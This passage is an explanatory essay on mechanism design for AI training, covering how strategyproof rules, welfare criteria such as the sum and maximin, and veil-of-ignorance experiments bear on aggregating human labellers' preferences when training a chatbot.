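The method needs the achievable policies to form a box, so that the developer can set the average amount of each feature anywhere between its limits without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if the median is negative. In effect, the labellers take a majority vote on each feature. Only the sign of a labeller's weight counts, and lying about it can only help the side the labeller opposes.

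The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because the box rules out some rankings. For example, someone whose favourite policy has a lot of both detail and humour must rank last the policy that has little of either.

Suppose three labellers have these weights, and the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

| | Detail | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Labeller 2 | 1 | −1 |
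| Labeller 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | −1 |

The sum criterion follows the average, so it chooses as much detail and humour as possible. The labellers get 2, 0 and 4, for a total of 6. The median method chooses detail without humour, which gives the labellers 4, 2 and −6, for a total of 0. Even if labeller 3 claimed that humour mattered a hundred times as much, the median would still be −1. The median method is truthful because it ignores the strength of people's preferences, which the sum criterion depends on.

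So if participants had voted for the sum criterion, the developer would not be following it here. Because of the incentive problem, the developer would instead be using something closer to majority rule, and anyone who voted for the sum to protect strongly felt minority interests would have reason to complain.

The paper's guarantees treat this as an error that shrinks. Write $d$ for the number of features and $n$ for the number of comparisons from each labeller. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

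$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The number $\kappa_i$ is large when labeller $i$'s comparisons reveal little about features that some possible policy would affect. It depends on every policy, since the others' reports might lead to any of them, whereas $\kappa^*$ depends only on the best policy. Collecting four times as many comparisons from a labeller halves the limit on what that labeller can gain. Doubling the number of labellers doubles the last term, and bringing it back down takes four times as many comparisons from each labeller, or eight times as many altogether.

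Some incentive to lie remains because estimates can be wrong. If a labeller likes humour only slightly, the method may estimate their weight on it as negative, and exaggerating makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this exaggeration is harmless, since it keeps the sign of the labeller's weight the same and only helps the method estimate that sign correctly.

The first term in the welfare bound is more doubtful because the proof relies on the median weight approaching the average as the developer adds labellers. This happens if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If two-thirds of the population gave humour a weight of −1 and one-third gave it 5, as in the table, the median would stay at −1 and the average at 1 however many people took part.

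The box is also a strong assumption for a language model, whose answers can't be both short and exhaustive. Suppose a response has room for either detail or humour. One labeller values detail at 5 and humour at 4, a second values them at 1 and 0, and a third at 3 and 6. The medians are 3 for detail and 4 for humour, so the method picks humour. If the first labeller claims to get nothing from humour, the median for humour falls to 0 and the method picks detail. That labeller gains a point, but the total value to all three falls from 10 to 9.

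### Measuring a policy by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, but they set aside the problem of estimating the weights and ask how to combine them. In their model, the policy faces a stream of queries, each with two possible responses. For query $z$, write $\alpha_z$ for the list of differences between the first response's features and the second's, and $p_z$ for the probability that the policy gives the first response. The policy's impact is

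$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

and its utility for a person with weights $\theta_n$ is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, which means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of $\psi$ and adding up the results. A policy that tosses a coin for every query has zero impact and gives everyone a utility of zero.

Suppose there is one query, and its first response has 2 more units of detail and 1 less unit of humour than its second. Compared with tossing a coin, a policy that gives the first response 80% of the time has an impact of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on detail and 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 on humour. The first labeller in the table, with weights of 3 on detail and −1 on humour, gains 2.1, and the third, with weights of −1 and 5, loses 2.1.

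The welfare a model produces is a complicated function of its parameters, but it depends on the model's impact simply as a weighted sum. The achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Maximising total utility therefore becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve reliably.

On this view, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each participant their favourite item from a menu of impacts that depends only on the other participants' reports. Lying can't change the menu, so it can only lead to a worse choice from it. Under the median method, for example, the third labeller's menu contains only policies with as little humour as possible, because the other two both asked for that and so fixed the median.

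It is hard to make one policy the favourite on every participant's menu at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that listing all the rules that do this is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options.

### Voting query by query

They do identify a large family of rules that work. For each query, every participant votes for one of the two responses, and the votes determine how often the policy gives each. The rule for turning votes into probabilities may differ between queries, but an extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and if everyone votes for the same response, the policy must always give it. Honest voting is then best, because a participant's utility is a sum over queries and each vote affects only its own query.

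Majority rule on every query belongs to this family, as does a rule that gives a cautious response unless two-thirds of participants vote for the bolder one. Stage one could therefore at least determine how much protection minorities receive. If the probability of each response equals its share of the votes, the result is random dictatorship, with a new dictator drawn for each query.

The developer can replace this lottery with a single model, whose varied answers produce the compromise, instead of training a separate model for each participant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the lottery's average impact, and therefore everyone's expected utility, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

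Their analysis is more favourable to ordinary RLHF than the Borda result is, because they assume that the trained model gives each response as often as the fitted formula predicts, instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. If the training queries resemble those the model later receives, pooled training has the same average impact as picking a labeller at random for each query and copying their choice. When labellers always choose the response they prefer, pooled training is one of the truthful voting rules.

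When participants' choices are noisy, labelling truthfully isn't their best strategy. Someone who labels as if their preferences were stronger than they are chooses more consistently, which moves the trained model further in their favour, and a bigger exaggeration always helps a little more.

This result depends heavily on there being only two responses to compare. If a chatbot can give three or more responses to the same prompt, and people may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. The running example is such a case, because people choose among X, Y and Z.

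### Limits on harm

Developers who care more about protecting people than about truthfulness can use the same framework to maximise total utility subject to a minimum for each person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. One possible minimum is zero, which leaves nobody worse off than if the model tossed coins. Another is the utility that person would get under random dictatorship. Setting everyone's minimum at the highest level that all can reach together gives maximin, with ties broken in favour of the larger total.

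The solution always maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the running example, suppose each group must get at least 3. The best policy behaves like X three-quarters of the time and like Z one-quarter of the time, which gives the groups 7.5, 7 and 3. Protecting C lowers the total by 1.5 points, to 17.5. This blend is also one of the best policies when C counts 1.75 times as much as the others, the weight at which X and Z tie.

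Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that this method is truthful, and the example shows that it isn't. The minimum protects people who are badly off, but it also rewards people who pretend to be. If C reports that X is worth 0 to it instead of 1, the developer has to use Z a third of the time to bring C's reported utility up to 3, and C's true utility rises to 3.67.

### What truthfulness cost in four datasets

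Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from real choices and used them to calculate how much welfare would be lost under random dictatorship. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators, and the food data from 19 participants in the 412 Food Rescue study, who each made 45 comparisons. The researchers measured welfare as the improvement over tossing a coin, so a loss of 26% means random dictatorship gives up about a quarter of the improvement that the sum criterion would achieve.

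| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss from the lottery was smaller when people agreed more. In this model the loss has no upper limit, because utilities can be negative, but all four losses are far from the worst case. The worst case arises only when a few people have very strong preferences and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Suppose that one person in a hundred would gain 1,000 points from one of two responses and the other 99 would gain 1 point each from the other. Random dictatorship would choose the majority's response 99% of the time, although the minority's response would produce about ten times as much total gain. The researchers did not find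 this pattern in their data.

The trolley figure is the least reliable. In a check on a sample of those respondents, the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with 88% for the kidney data. The assumption that utilities are weighted sums was better supported. The researchers also fitted curved utilities, in which an extra unit of a feature can matter more or less as the amount grows. Assuming linear utilities when the true ones were curved would have reduced welfare by at most 4%.

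The sum criterion, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people. When the researchers left out one of them, nearly everyone else's welfare rose. Protecting a minority seems to involve this kind of loss to others, though a developer might want to look closely at those few people's preferences before accepting them at face value.

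These calculations estimate how much improvement is lost by ensuring truthfulness, but not how much damage lies would otherwise do, because the respondents had no model to manipulate. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots but would matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. They left this remark out of the revision. If the remark was correct, a developer who ensured truthfulness now would give up between a sixth and two-fifths of the achievable improvement to prevent something that rarely happens.

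### Limiting what a group can gain

Some developers have only pooled comparisons, with no record of who made which. Random dictatorship is then impossible in general, because it needs to know how many people have each option as their favourite. In the running example, two groups rank the options X, Y, Z and one ranks them Z, Y, X. Now imagine three other groups, with the rankings X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; and Z, X, Y. In both populations, two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer X to Z and two-thirds prefer Y to Z. The pooled comparisons are identical, but Y is nobody's favourite in the first population and a third of people's favourite in the second. (With only two responses the problem disappears, since the vote shares are the shares of favourites.)

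Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, offer a weaker guarantee for this situation. Their method works out which shares of favourites could have produced the pooled comparisons, and then builds a policy that roughly follows those shares. The guarantee limits how far a group of people with the same favourite can push that favourite by lying together. If the group makes up a share $w$ of the population, the policy chooses its favourite with probability at most

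$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \text{where } \gamma_1 > 0 \text{ and } \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

Random dictatorship achieves the strictest version, with $\gamma_1 = 1$, so a group with a third of the population never gets more than a third of the probability. If both constants were ½, no lie by C could raise the probability of Z above two-thirds. Ordinary RLHF without the drift penalty has no such limit. When there are only two responses, it always chooses the one preferred by a group with 51% of the population.

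Kim and colleagues stress that this differs from strategyproofness. C might still gain by lying, but only by less than the limit. The policy also has to give each option at least some fraction of its supporters' share, but only first choices count as support. The policy therefore never has to choose Y, which all three groups would accept as a compromise.

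## Will people state their criterion sincerely if they can foresee its result?

Many people probably won't state their criterion sincerely if a lot depends on the answer and they can see which criterion suits them. In the first stage of a two-stage design, participants are asked which welfare criterion they think is right. Those who can work out which policy each criterion would lead to may instead choose the one that would give them the best model.

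### The price of a sincere vote

Suppose A and C believe in maximin, B believes in the sum, and a majority vote settles the criterion. Assume for now that all three groups will report their preferences truthfully in stage two. If everyone votes sincerely, maximin wins by two votes to one, and the developer trains Y, which gives each group 5. If A votes against its own belief and chooses the sum, the developer trains X and A gets 10, a gain of 5. If the developer uses VCG charges under the sum criterion, A must also pay the charge of 4 worked out earlier, which reduces its gain to 1.

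A may still vote sincerely, because it may care about the criterion as well as the result. In Abramowitz and Mattei's example of mixing the two, someone wants plurality voting to choose the best paper at a conference, unless their own paper wins, in which case any rule will do. If $s$ is the value A places on using maximin, in the same points as its utility, A votes sincerely when $s$ is above 5 without charges, or above 1 with them. The charge therefore makes it easier for A to be sincere, although nobody designed it to do so. It wouldn't have this effect on B, because B's charge is zero, so B would still gain 3 points from X even if it also believed in maximin.

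B and C each gain from the criterion they believe in, so their votes reveal little about their motives. Only A has to choose between its belief and its interest, so only A's vote could show which matters more to it.

Now drop the assumption that people tell the truth in stage two. Under maximin, A can tell the lie described earlier, that Y is worth 0 to it, and get X and its 10 points free of charge. If A helps to elect the sum, it keeps only 6 after paying. A will therefore vote for maximin, exactly as a sincere believer would, and lie afterwards. The group elects maximin and receives the policy that maximin rejects. (C can retaliate by reporting X at 0. Every policy then has a reported minimum of 0, and the outcome depends on how the developer breaks ties.)

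People may vote for a criterion because it is easy to manipulate and they plan to manipulate it in stage two. A developer who looked only at stage one would think the vote had gone well, but they can't infer much from votes that look sincere unless stage two also gives people no reason to misreport their preferences.

The number of voters matters too. A's vote decides the outcome here, but one vote among thousands hardly ever does. If A had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, the expected gain from an insincere vote would fall from 5 points to 0.0005. The value of $s$ would shrink by the same factor, so whichever was larger would stay larger. But people may also get satisfaction from voting for what they believe in, whatever the outcome, and that satisfaction doesn't depend on the chance of being decisive. A large public vote is therefore likely to be more sincere than a vote among a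 few organisations.

### When a median vote is strategyproof

Participants could also report a value of $p$, which ranges from 1 for the average down to $-\infty$ for maximin, and the developer could take the median. This is strategyproof if everyone's preferences over $p$ are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they lie from it in either direction.

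Suppose your favourite is 0.5 and the median turns out to be 0.2. You would like a higher median, but reporting a number above 0.5 changes nothing, because you are already above the median. Reporting a number below 0.2 can only lower it. The same argument works in reverse for someone whose favourite lies below the median.

People who care about the criterion for its own sake may well have single-peaked preferences. Someone whose favourite is 0.5 would presumably rather have 0.3 than −1. But people who care only about the policy judge a value of $p$ by the policy it selects. With X, Y and Z as the candidates, every $p$ above about 0.30 selects X and every $p$ below it selects Y. A wants X, so it likes all the values above that threshold equally, and reporting $p = 1$ can never hurt it. The median vote still gives A no reason to misreport what it wants, but its report reflects only its preference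 for X and contains no information about its idea of fairness.

A fourth policy can make matters worse. Suppose V gives A, B and C utilities of 4, 7 and 7.

| Value of $p$ | Policy selected | Utility of A |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.77 | X | 10 |
| −4.1 to 0.77 | V | 4 |
| below −4.1 | Y | 5 |

A now likes high values best, very low values second best and the middle least, so its preferences are no longer single-peaked. If B reports 0.5 and C reports maximin, A's honest report of 1 makes the median 0.5, and A gets 4 from V. If A, the group with most to gain from the sum criterion, instead pretends to favour maximin, the median becomes maximin, and A gets 5 from Y.

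Mixed motives can have the same effect without V. If A believes in maximin but also wants X, it likes the criterion less as $p$ rises, until $p$ passes 0.30 and X replaces Y. Its preferences therefore have two peaks, one at maximin and one just above 0.30. A developer with pilot data could at least check how often the selected policy changes as $p$ varies. If it changes just once, people who care only about the policy have no reason to misstate which values of $p$ they prefer, though people with mixed motives still might.

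### Evidence from votes on voting rules

This would matter less if people mostly ignored their own interests. The 2015 post *mechanism design and voting* assumes that people vote mainly for what they think is good for society. Researchers have tested this by having people choose a voting rule and then live with its results, much as they would in stage one.

*Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 252 people in Britain and France. Groups of 21 held elections among five candidates. The researchers placed each person at random on a scale from 0 to 20 and paid them more the closer the winner was to their position. Each group held four elections under plurality, in which people vote for one candidate, and four under approval voting, in which they vote for as many as they like. The average payoff was the same under both rules, but approval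 voting spread the money more evenly. On average, 19 of the 21 people earned something under approval voting, compared with 17.6 under plurality.

The participants then chose a rule for extra elections in which they would have new positions. In one condition they learned their new position before choosing, and in the other only afterwards. The researchers applied the choice of one randomly drawn person, so nobody had a reason to choose a rule they didn't prefer. They also used two survey questions to measure how egalitarian each participant was outside the laboratory.

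| Going from the lowest to the highest value of | Position known | Position unknown |
|---|---|---|
| own financial advantage from approval voting | +30 points | no clear effect |
| egalitarianism | +15 points | +30 points |

The figures are changes in the probability of choosing approval voting, in percentage points. Values seem to have mattered even when people knew which rule would benefit them, but about half as much as self-interest did. The estimates are imprecise. When people knew their positions, neither effect was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, nor was the difference in egalitarianism's effect between the two conditions. More convincingly, egalitarians favoured approval voting only in sessions where it had produced more equal payoffs, so they seem to have judged the rule by how it distributed the money.

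*Citizens' Preferences about Voting Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2015) gives clearer evidence of self-interest. During the 2012 French presidential election, more than 5,150 people took part in an online study in which they voted for the real candidates under four different rules and said which rule they liked most. About a quarter preferred the existing two-round system, which favours the candidates of the two main parties. Supporters of those two candidates were about 20 percentage points more likely to prefer it than other participants. Ideology had an effect of about 10 points, with right-wing voters more likely to prefer rules that allow a vote for only one candidate.

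The 20-point gap doesn't quite refute the post's premise, because people may support a candidate they think would be best for the country, and Blais and colleagues did not examine where these preferences came from. Someone who votes entirely for the social good can still choose a rule because it helps their side. This is nearly as bad for a two-stage design as selfishness. A participant who sincerely believes that a chatbot should be cautious, for everyone's benefit, has a motive to name whichever criterion produces a cautious chatbot.

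The best evidence for the premise comes from citizens' assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, which Blais and colleagues summarise. Randomly selected citizens spent almost a year studying electoral systems before recommending one, which is more time than most AI developers would give participants. The researchers who followed the assemblies found that members based their decisions on democratic principles and that party loyalty seemed to have no effect.

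### Evidence from votes on redistribution

Choosing how much to redistribute is closer to choosing a welfare criterion, and self-interest looks stronger in that choice. In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) gave 336 students at Brown University provisional earnings between $0.11 and $100, spread in proportion to American incomes. Each student chose a tax rate from 0% to 100%, with the proceeds to be divided equally. One randomly drawn student's choice took effect.

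Students first chose a tax rate as observers whose own pay didn't depend on redistribution. In most sessions, though, a higher rate cost them a small fee. In those sessions they chose a positive rate three-quarters of the time, giving up $2.25 on average, about 10% of their expected pay, to reduce inequality among the others by 41%. In some sessions, students later chose a rate after learning their own rank. Those in the top half chose an average rate of 20.7%, and those in the bottom half chose 83.1%.

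Durante and colleagues estimated that the students gave 81% of the weight to their own income, 15% to avoiding risk to that income, 3% to the income of the poorest person and 1% to the group's total income. When luck or family background determined the initial earnings, the weight on the poorest person's income rose to 10%. Of the students who would have earned most with no tax, 31.5% acted against their interest by choosing a positive rate, but that rate could be as low as 10%. In a vote between two criteria, A can't make such a small concession, because A has to give up either all 5 points or none.

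Two other experiments had similar results. Czarnik, in *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, asked people for a fair division before they knew their own position, then observed what they did when their own money was at stake. The vast majority abandoned the norm they had endorsed. Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, found that people's proposals for redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their income.

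Even when some voters are fair-minded, their votes may not affect the result. Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2011) had groups of "rich" and "poor" participants vote on redistribution by majority. When the poor were in the majority, the results looked as if everyone had voted selfishly, because the poor could win without fair-minded rich voters. Inequality aversion was more likely to matter when the rich were in the majority. The running example resembles the second case, because A and B both gain from the sum, and maximin can win only if one of them votes against its interest.

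Together, these results suggest that the post's premise is too strong for a vote on the welfare criterion. People act on their values, especially when it costs them little, as Durante's observers did, but most seem to choose what benefits them when they know that a rule will cost them a lot. The experiments used students or other volunteers and modest sums of money, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be among people helping to train a chatbot.

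### Choosing without knowing one's own position

People may misstate their criterion if they know which one suits them, so a developer could ask before they know. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Since they can't tell which principles would favour them, they have to consider everyone's position.

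Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose. Harsanyi reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should maximise their expected utility. In the running example, X has an expected utility of $(10 + 8 + 1)/3 = 6.33$ and Y has 5, so a rational chooser picks X and, in general, the sum criterion. Rawls thought that people would play safe and choose maximin, which makes the worst position as good as possible and so selects Y. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity.

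People behind the veil therefore give up less by stating their criterion sincerely, though the veil doesn't settle which criterion is right. Suppose A believes in maximin and has an equal chance of ending up in each group's position. It expects to gain only 1.33 points if the sum replaces maximin, compared with 5 when it knows its position. With VCG charges, the expected gain disappears in this example because the average charge is also 1.33.

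A choice made behind the veil may reflect caution as well as fairness. Someone who dislikes risk might judge an uncertain position by the average of $u^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}$$

This ranks policies in the same order as the power mean $M_p$. A selfish but cautious person and a person who dislikes inequality could therefore report the same $p$. Harsanyi would reply that the utilities should already include people's attitudes to risk, which leaves $p = 1$, but a developer's utility scale may not include those attitudes. Bjerk concludes that most of his participants wanted redistribution as insurance against their own bad luck, although a sizeable minority behaved differently.

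### Principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea on a choice similar to the one between the sum and maximin. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different density, and earned a bonus for each tree in their own field. An AI assistant could follow one of two principles, either collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or helping the worst-off players.

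The researchers told each participant that they alone would choose the principle, so there was no vote to manipulate. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others learned it only afterwards. In four of the five studies, those who didn't know were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. Their odds of choosing that principle were 9.3 times as high in the first study and 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share choosing it from 50% to 72%. The first study was one of the smaller ones, while the second and third had almost 900 people each.

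In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the harvests. The veil then had no significant effect. They suggest that people need a principle described in words before they will reason about it morally.

The studies also tested whether participants would stand by their choice. After the harvest, each participant received a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off received that help, then moved to a good field where the same principle would work against them. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then moved to a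 position where that principle would work against them, 29% and 33% respectively chose it again.

This looks more encouraging than Czarnik's result, but the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to the principle. The comparison may also exaggerate the veil's effect. People who know they have a poor field can choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest, and they would naturally change their minds if they moved to a good one. The 30% figure includes such people, and the veil may have kept them out of the other group.

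The researchers think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just told an AI to help the most disadvantaged players is likely to mention fairness whatever their original motive. Bjerk's conclusion that people mostly want insurance could therefore still be right.

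### Using a veil in AI training

The researchers in these experiments could hide people's positions because they had assigned those positions themselves. People who help to train a chatbot already know what language they speak, what their politics are and whether they want blunt medical advice. A developer can't make them forget, and asking them to imagine not knowing is a much weaker intervention than the one Weidinger and colleagues tested.

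People may know which group they belong to without knowing which criterion favours it. A developer could hold the vote before any candidate policies exist, when nobody can look up the utilities. Blais and colleagues did not expect French voters to foresee how unfamiliar voting rules would affect their candidates, and "power mean" is surely even less familiar. But people will still act on guesses. When Durante and colleagues asked students to choose a tax rate before learning their rank, those who expected to finish first or second chose 3.3% on average, and those who expected to finish in the bottom three chose 76.4%. Only 20% of the guesses fell in the right range. An early vote could therefore give a developer self-interested answers based on wrong guesses.

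A developer with pilot data could instead hide which group gets which result. Participants would see that one policy gives three groups 10, 8 and 1 and another gives each of them 5, without learning what the policies are or which group is theirs. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* proposes this kind of deliberate ignorance as a practical counterpart to Rawls's thought experiment. The fifth study by Weidinger and colleagues suggests also describing each criterion in words, since charts alone may not be enough. The method should work best with many groups of similar size, because a small minority that expects to be unhappy with most models could easily guess which results are its own.

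Using the same criterion for many decisions also creates uncertainty, because a group that gains from the sum in this year's model may lose from it in next year's, when the disputed questions are different. This uncertainty helps only if groups' positions change. If C speaks a language that few other users speak, it will probably be in the minority every time, and it will know this when it votes.

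The developer could also ask people who won't use the model, like Durante's observers. This removes most of the self-interest, but it gives the choice of criterion to people who don't have to live with the result. Asking outsiders might suit a specialised model for a few hospitals better than a chatbot meant for everyone. The hospitals know their own preferences and can estimate one another's, so a developer who lets them choose the criterion should expect strategic votes.

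Whichever method the developer uses, the vote has to stay binding after people discover their positions, or the people it disadvantages will ask for another vote. A veil can cover only stage one, because participants in stage two have to know what they want in order to report it. A could sincerely choose maximin without knowing its own position and still gain 5 points later by reporting that Y is worth nothing to it.

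## Why should a joint mechanism do at least as well in theory?

The best joint mechanism can't do worse than the best two-stage design, because a joint mechanism can reproduce any two-stage result. But the comparison needs a measure of what counts as better, and the participants disagree about that measure.

The joint formula $F$ can be the two-stage formula, as noted at the start, but people may not give the same answers under both designs. In a two-stage design, participants know which criterion won when they report their preferences, which they wouldn't know if they answered everything on one questionnaire. The revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design, deals with this problem.

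### The revelation principle

Suppose the participants in an arbitrary two-stage procedure are in equilibrium, so nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Participant $i$'s private information $\theta_i$ includes their utilities, the criterion they believe in and how much they care about it. Their strategy $\sigma_i$ specifies which criterion they name in stage one and which preferences they report after each possible result. Let $G$ be the policy and charges that the strategies lead to.

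The developer can now build a joint mechanism that asks everyone for their $\theta_i$, works out what each person would have done in the two stages, and carries out the result:

$$F(\theta) = G\big(\sigma_1(\theta_1), \dots, \sigma_n(\theta_n)\big)$$

If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. If participant $i$ claims some other $\theta_i'$, the outcome is what $i$ would have got in the original procedure by acting like a person with that information. But $i$ could already have done that, and in equilibrium it wouldn't have helped:

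$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_i\big(G(\sigma_i(\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[U_i\big(G(\sigma_i(\theta_i'), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big)\right]$$

Here $U_i$ is $i$'s true utility after charges. Honesty is therefore a best choice in the joint mechanism.

In the running example, X gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 8 and 1, and Y gives each of them 5. Suppose again that A and C believe in maximin, B believes in the sum, and everyone reports their utilities truthfully. A wouldn't give up any utility for its belief, so it votes for the sum, pays its VCG charge of 4 for X and ends up with 6 instead of 5. In the joint version, A honestly says that it believes in maximin, and the software casts A's vote for the sum. The developer still trains X and charges A 4. A has no reason to lie about its belief, because the software already casts the vote that suits A best.

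Every equilibrium result of a two-stage procedure is therefore also the result of a truthful joint mechanism. For any measure $V$ of how good a result is,

$$\max_{\text{joint}} V \;\ge\; \max_{\text{two-stage}} V$$

The proof doesn't show that the left side is ever larger than the right. It also doesn't give a method for finding the best joint mechanism, which can be hard to compute.

### What the proof takes for granted

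Both designs must meet the same standard of honesty. In lecture slides, Nisarg Shah states the principle separately for two standards. Gibbard proved the version for strategyproof mechanisms in 1973, and several economists proved a Bayesian version later in the 1970s. In the Bayesian version, honesty only has to be a participant's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others and provided that the others are honest too. If a developer required strategyproofness of the joint design but only a Bayesian equilibrium of the two-stage one, the two-stage design could easily do better, because fewer mechanisms pass the stricter test.

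The developer also has to stick to its rules. Once A has revealed that X is worth 10 to it, a developer that could change the rules might charge A nearly 10 instead of 4. A would expect this and hide its preferences. In a two-stage design, participants reveal less at a time, and the developer publicly announces a criterion before it sees anyone's utilities.

A related difficulty arises if the developer doesn't know beforehand how preferences vary across the population. Feng and Liu (2026) study a designer who has to learn this from how people behave under the mechanism. A designer who collected everyone's full information would learn more than the original mechanism revealed, and this might change which mechanism looks best. Feng and Liu's version of the revelation principle therefore filters the reports so that the designer learns only what the original mechanism would have revealed.

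Finally, the participants have to play the equilibrium. The joint mechanism above calculates what everyone would have done in the two-stage procedure, and it guarantees honesty only if that calculation is correct. If A would have voted sincerely out of habit, the software will cast the wrong vote for it. The joint mechanism may also have other equilibria, and the proof doesn't show that participants will settle on the honest one.

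### Which yardstick?

The inequality holds whether $V$ is the total utility or the utility of the worst-off group. But the joint mechanism that achieves the best total will usually differ from the one that achieves the best minimum, and the developer can build only one. Calling either one "optimal" assumes a choice between total and minimum, which was supposed to be addressed in stage one.

One result is Pareto better than another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so supporters of the sum and of maximin should both welcome it. Such comparisons can sometimes settle an argument about rules. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, study groups that each decide how to cast their block of votes between two options, as American states do in presidential elections. Whatever the other groups do, each group does best for its members by giving all its votes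 to the option most of them prefer. But if every group has less than half the votes, there is another set of rules that would make every group better off on average if they all adopted it. In a calculation based on the 50 states and the District of Columbia, all of them did better when each split its votes in proportion to its popular vote.

Pareto comparisons can't rank X against Y, because A and B prefer X and C prefers Y. They do support the weaker claim that a joint design need not be worse, because some joint mechanism gives every participant exactly what the two-stage design would. A might still care that the group openly voted on its criterion, and a vote simulated by software may not satisfy A. The revelation principle covers only final outcomes, so it doesn't account for this possible loss.

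The developer could instead measure satisfaction with both the policy and the criterion. Suppose each group gains $s$ points of satisfaction if the developer uses the criterion it believes in. Choosing the sum, and so X, gives a total satisfaction of $19 + s$, because only B believes in the sum. Choosing maximin, and so Y, gives $15 + 2s$. The sum gives the higher total if $s$ is below 4, and maximin does if $s$ is above 4. But adding up satisfaction applies the sum criterion again, so this method is not neutral between the two criteria. The least satisfied group is C with 1 point under X and B with 5 points under Y, so a supporter of maximin would choose maximin whatever the value of $s$.

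A higher-order criterion might avoid this, because people who disagree about the welfare criterion may still agree on how a group should treat disagreements about it. *mechanism design and voting*, the 2015 post that proposed the two-step procedure, gives the example of someone who wants a committee to reflect other people's preferences as well as their own, even if the same bills would pass either way. Proportional representation may partly satisfy that wish. A group that shared such a view could use it to judge both designs.

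But the group would have to settle on that view before using it to design a joint mechanism, which amounts to a first stage one level up. A mechanism can let the welfare criterion and the policy depend on each other, but something has to stay fixed while the developer builds it. The theoretical argument therefore shows that once people agree on a standard, forbidding the mechanism to use all the reports together has no advantage. It can't show that they should decide everything jointly.

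### Where strict gains come from

If designs are judged by total satisfaction, a joint mechanism can do strictly better because it can take the stakes into account when it chooses the criterion. Suppose $s$ is 5. With the original utilities, maximin gives a total satisfaction of 25 and the sum gives 24. If X is worth 14 to A instead of 10, the sum gives 28 and maximin still gives 25. Nobody's belief about fairness has changed, so the honest reports in stage one are the same in both cases. A two-stage design therefore has to use the same criterion in both, and in one of them that criterion gives the lower total.

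A joint mechanism can also gain by improving incentives. The 2015 post mentioned this possibility, describing it as compensating people in one part for honesty in the other. Suppose A's vote decides between the criteria, and A doesn't care which one the developer uses. With VCG charges in stage two, A gains 1 point by voting for the sum. The developer can get A to vote for maximin, which A believes in, by charging a fee of slightly more than 1 for a deciding vote for the sum. Without those charges, the fee would have to exceed 5.

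A developer who designed the two parts in isolation might charge 5 for the vote and 4 for the policy, or 9 altogether. Taking both parts into account reduces this to 5. The saving matters because an excessive fee also discourages honest people. Write $f$ for the fee, and suppose now that A values the use of its preferred criterion at $s$. With the VCG charge in place, A votes sincerely under these conditions:

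| A believes in | Gain from a deciding vote for the sum | A votes sincerely if |
|---|---|---|
| maximin | $1 - s - f$ | $s > 1 - f$ |
| the sum | $1 + s - f$ | $s > f - 1$ |

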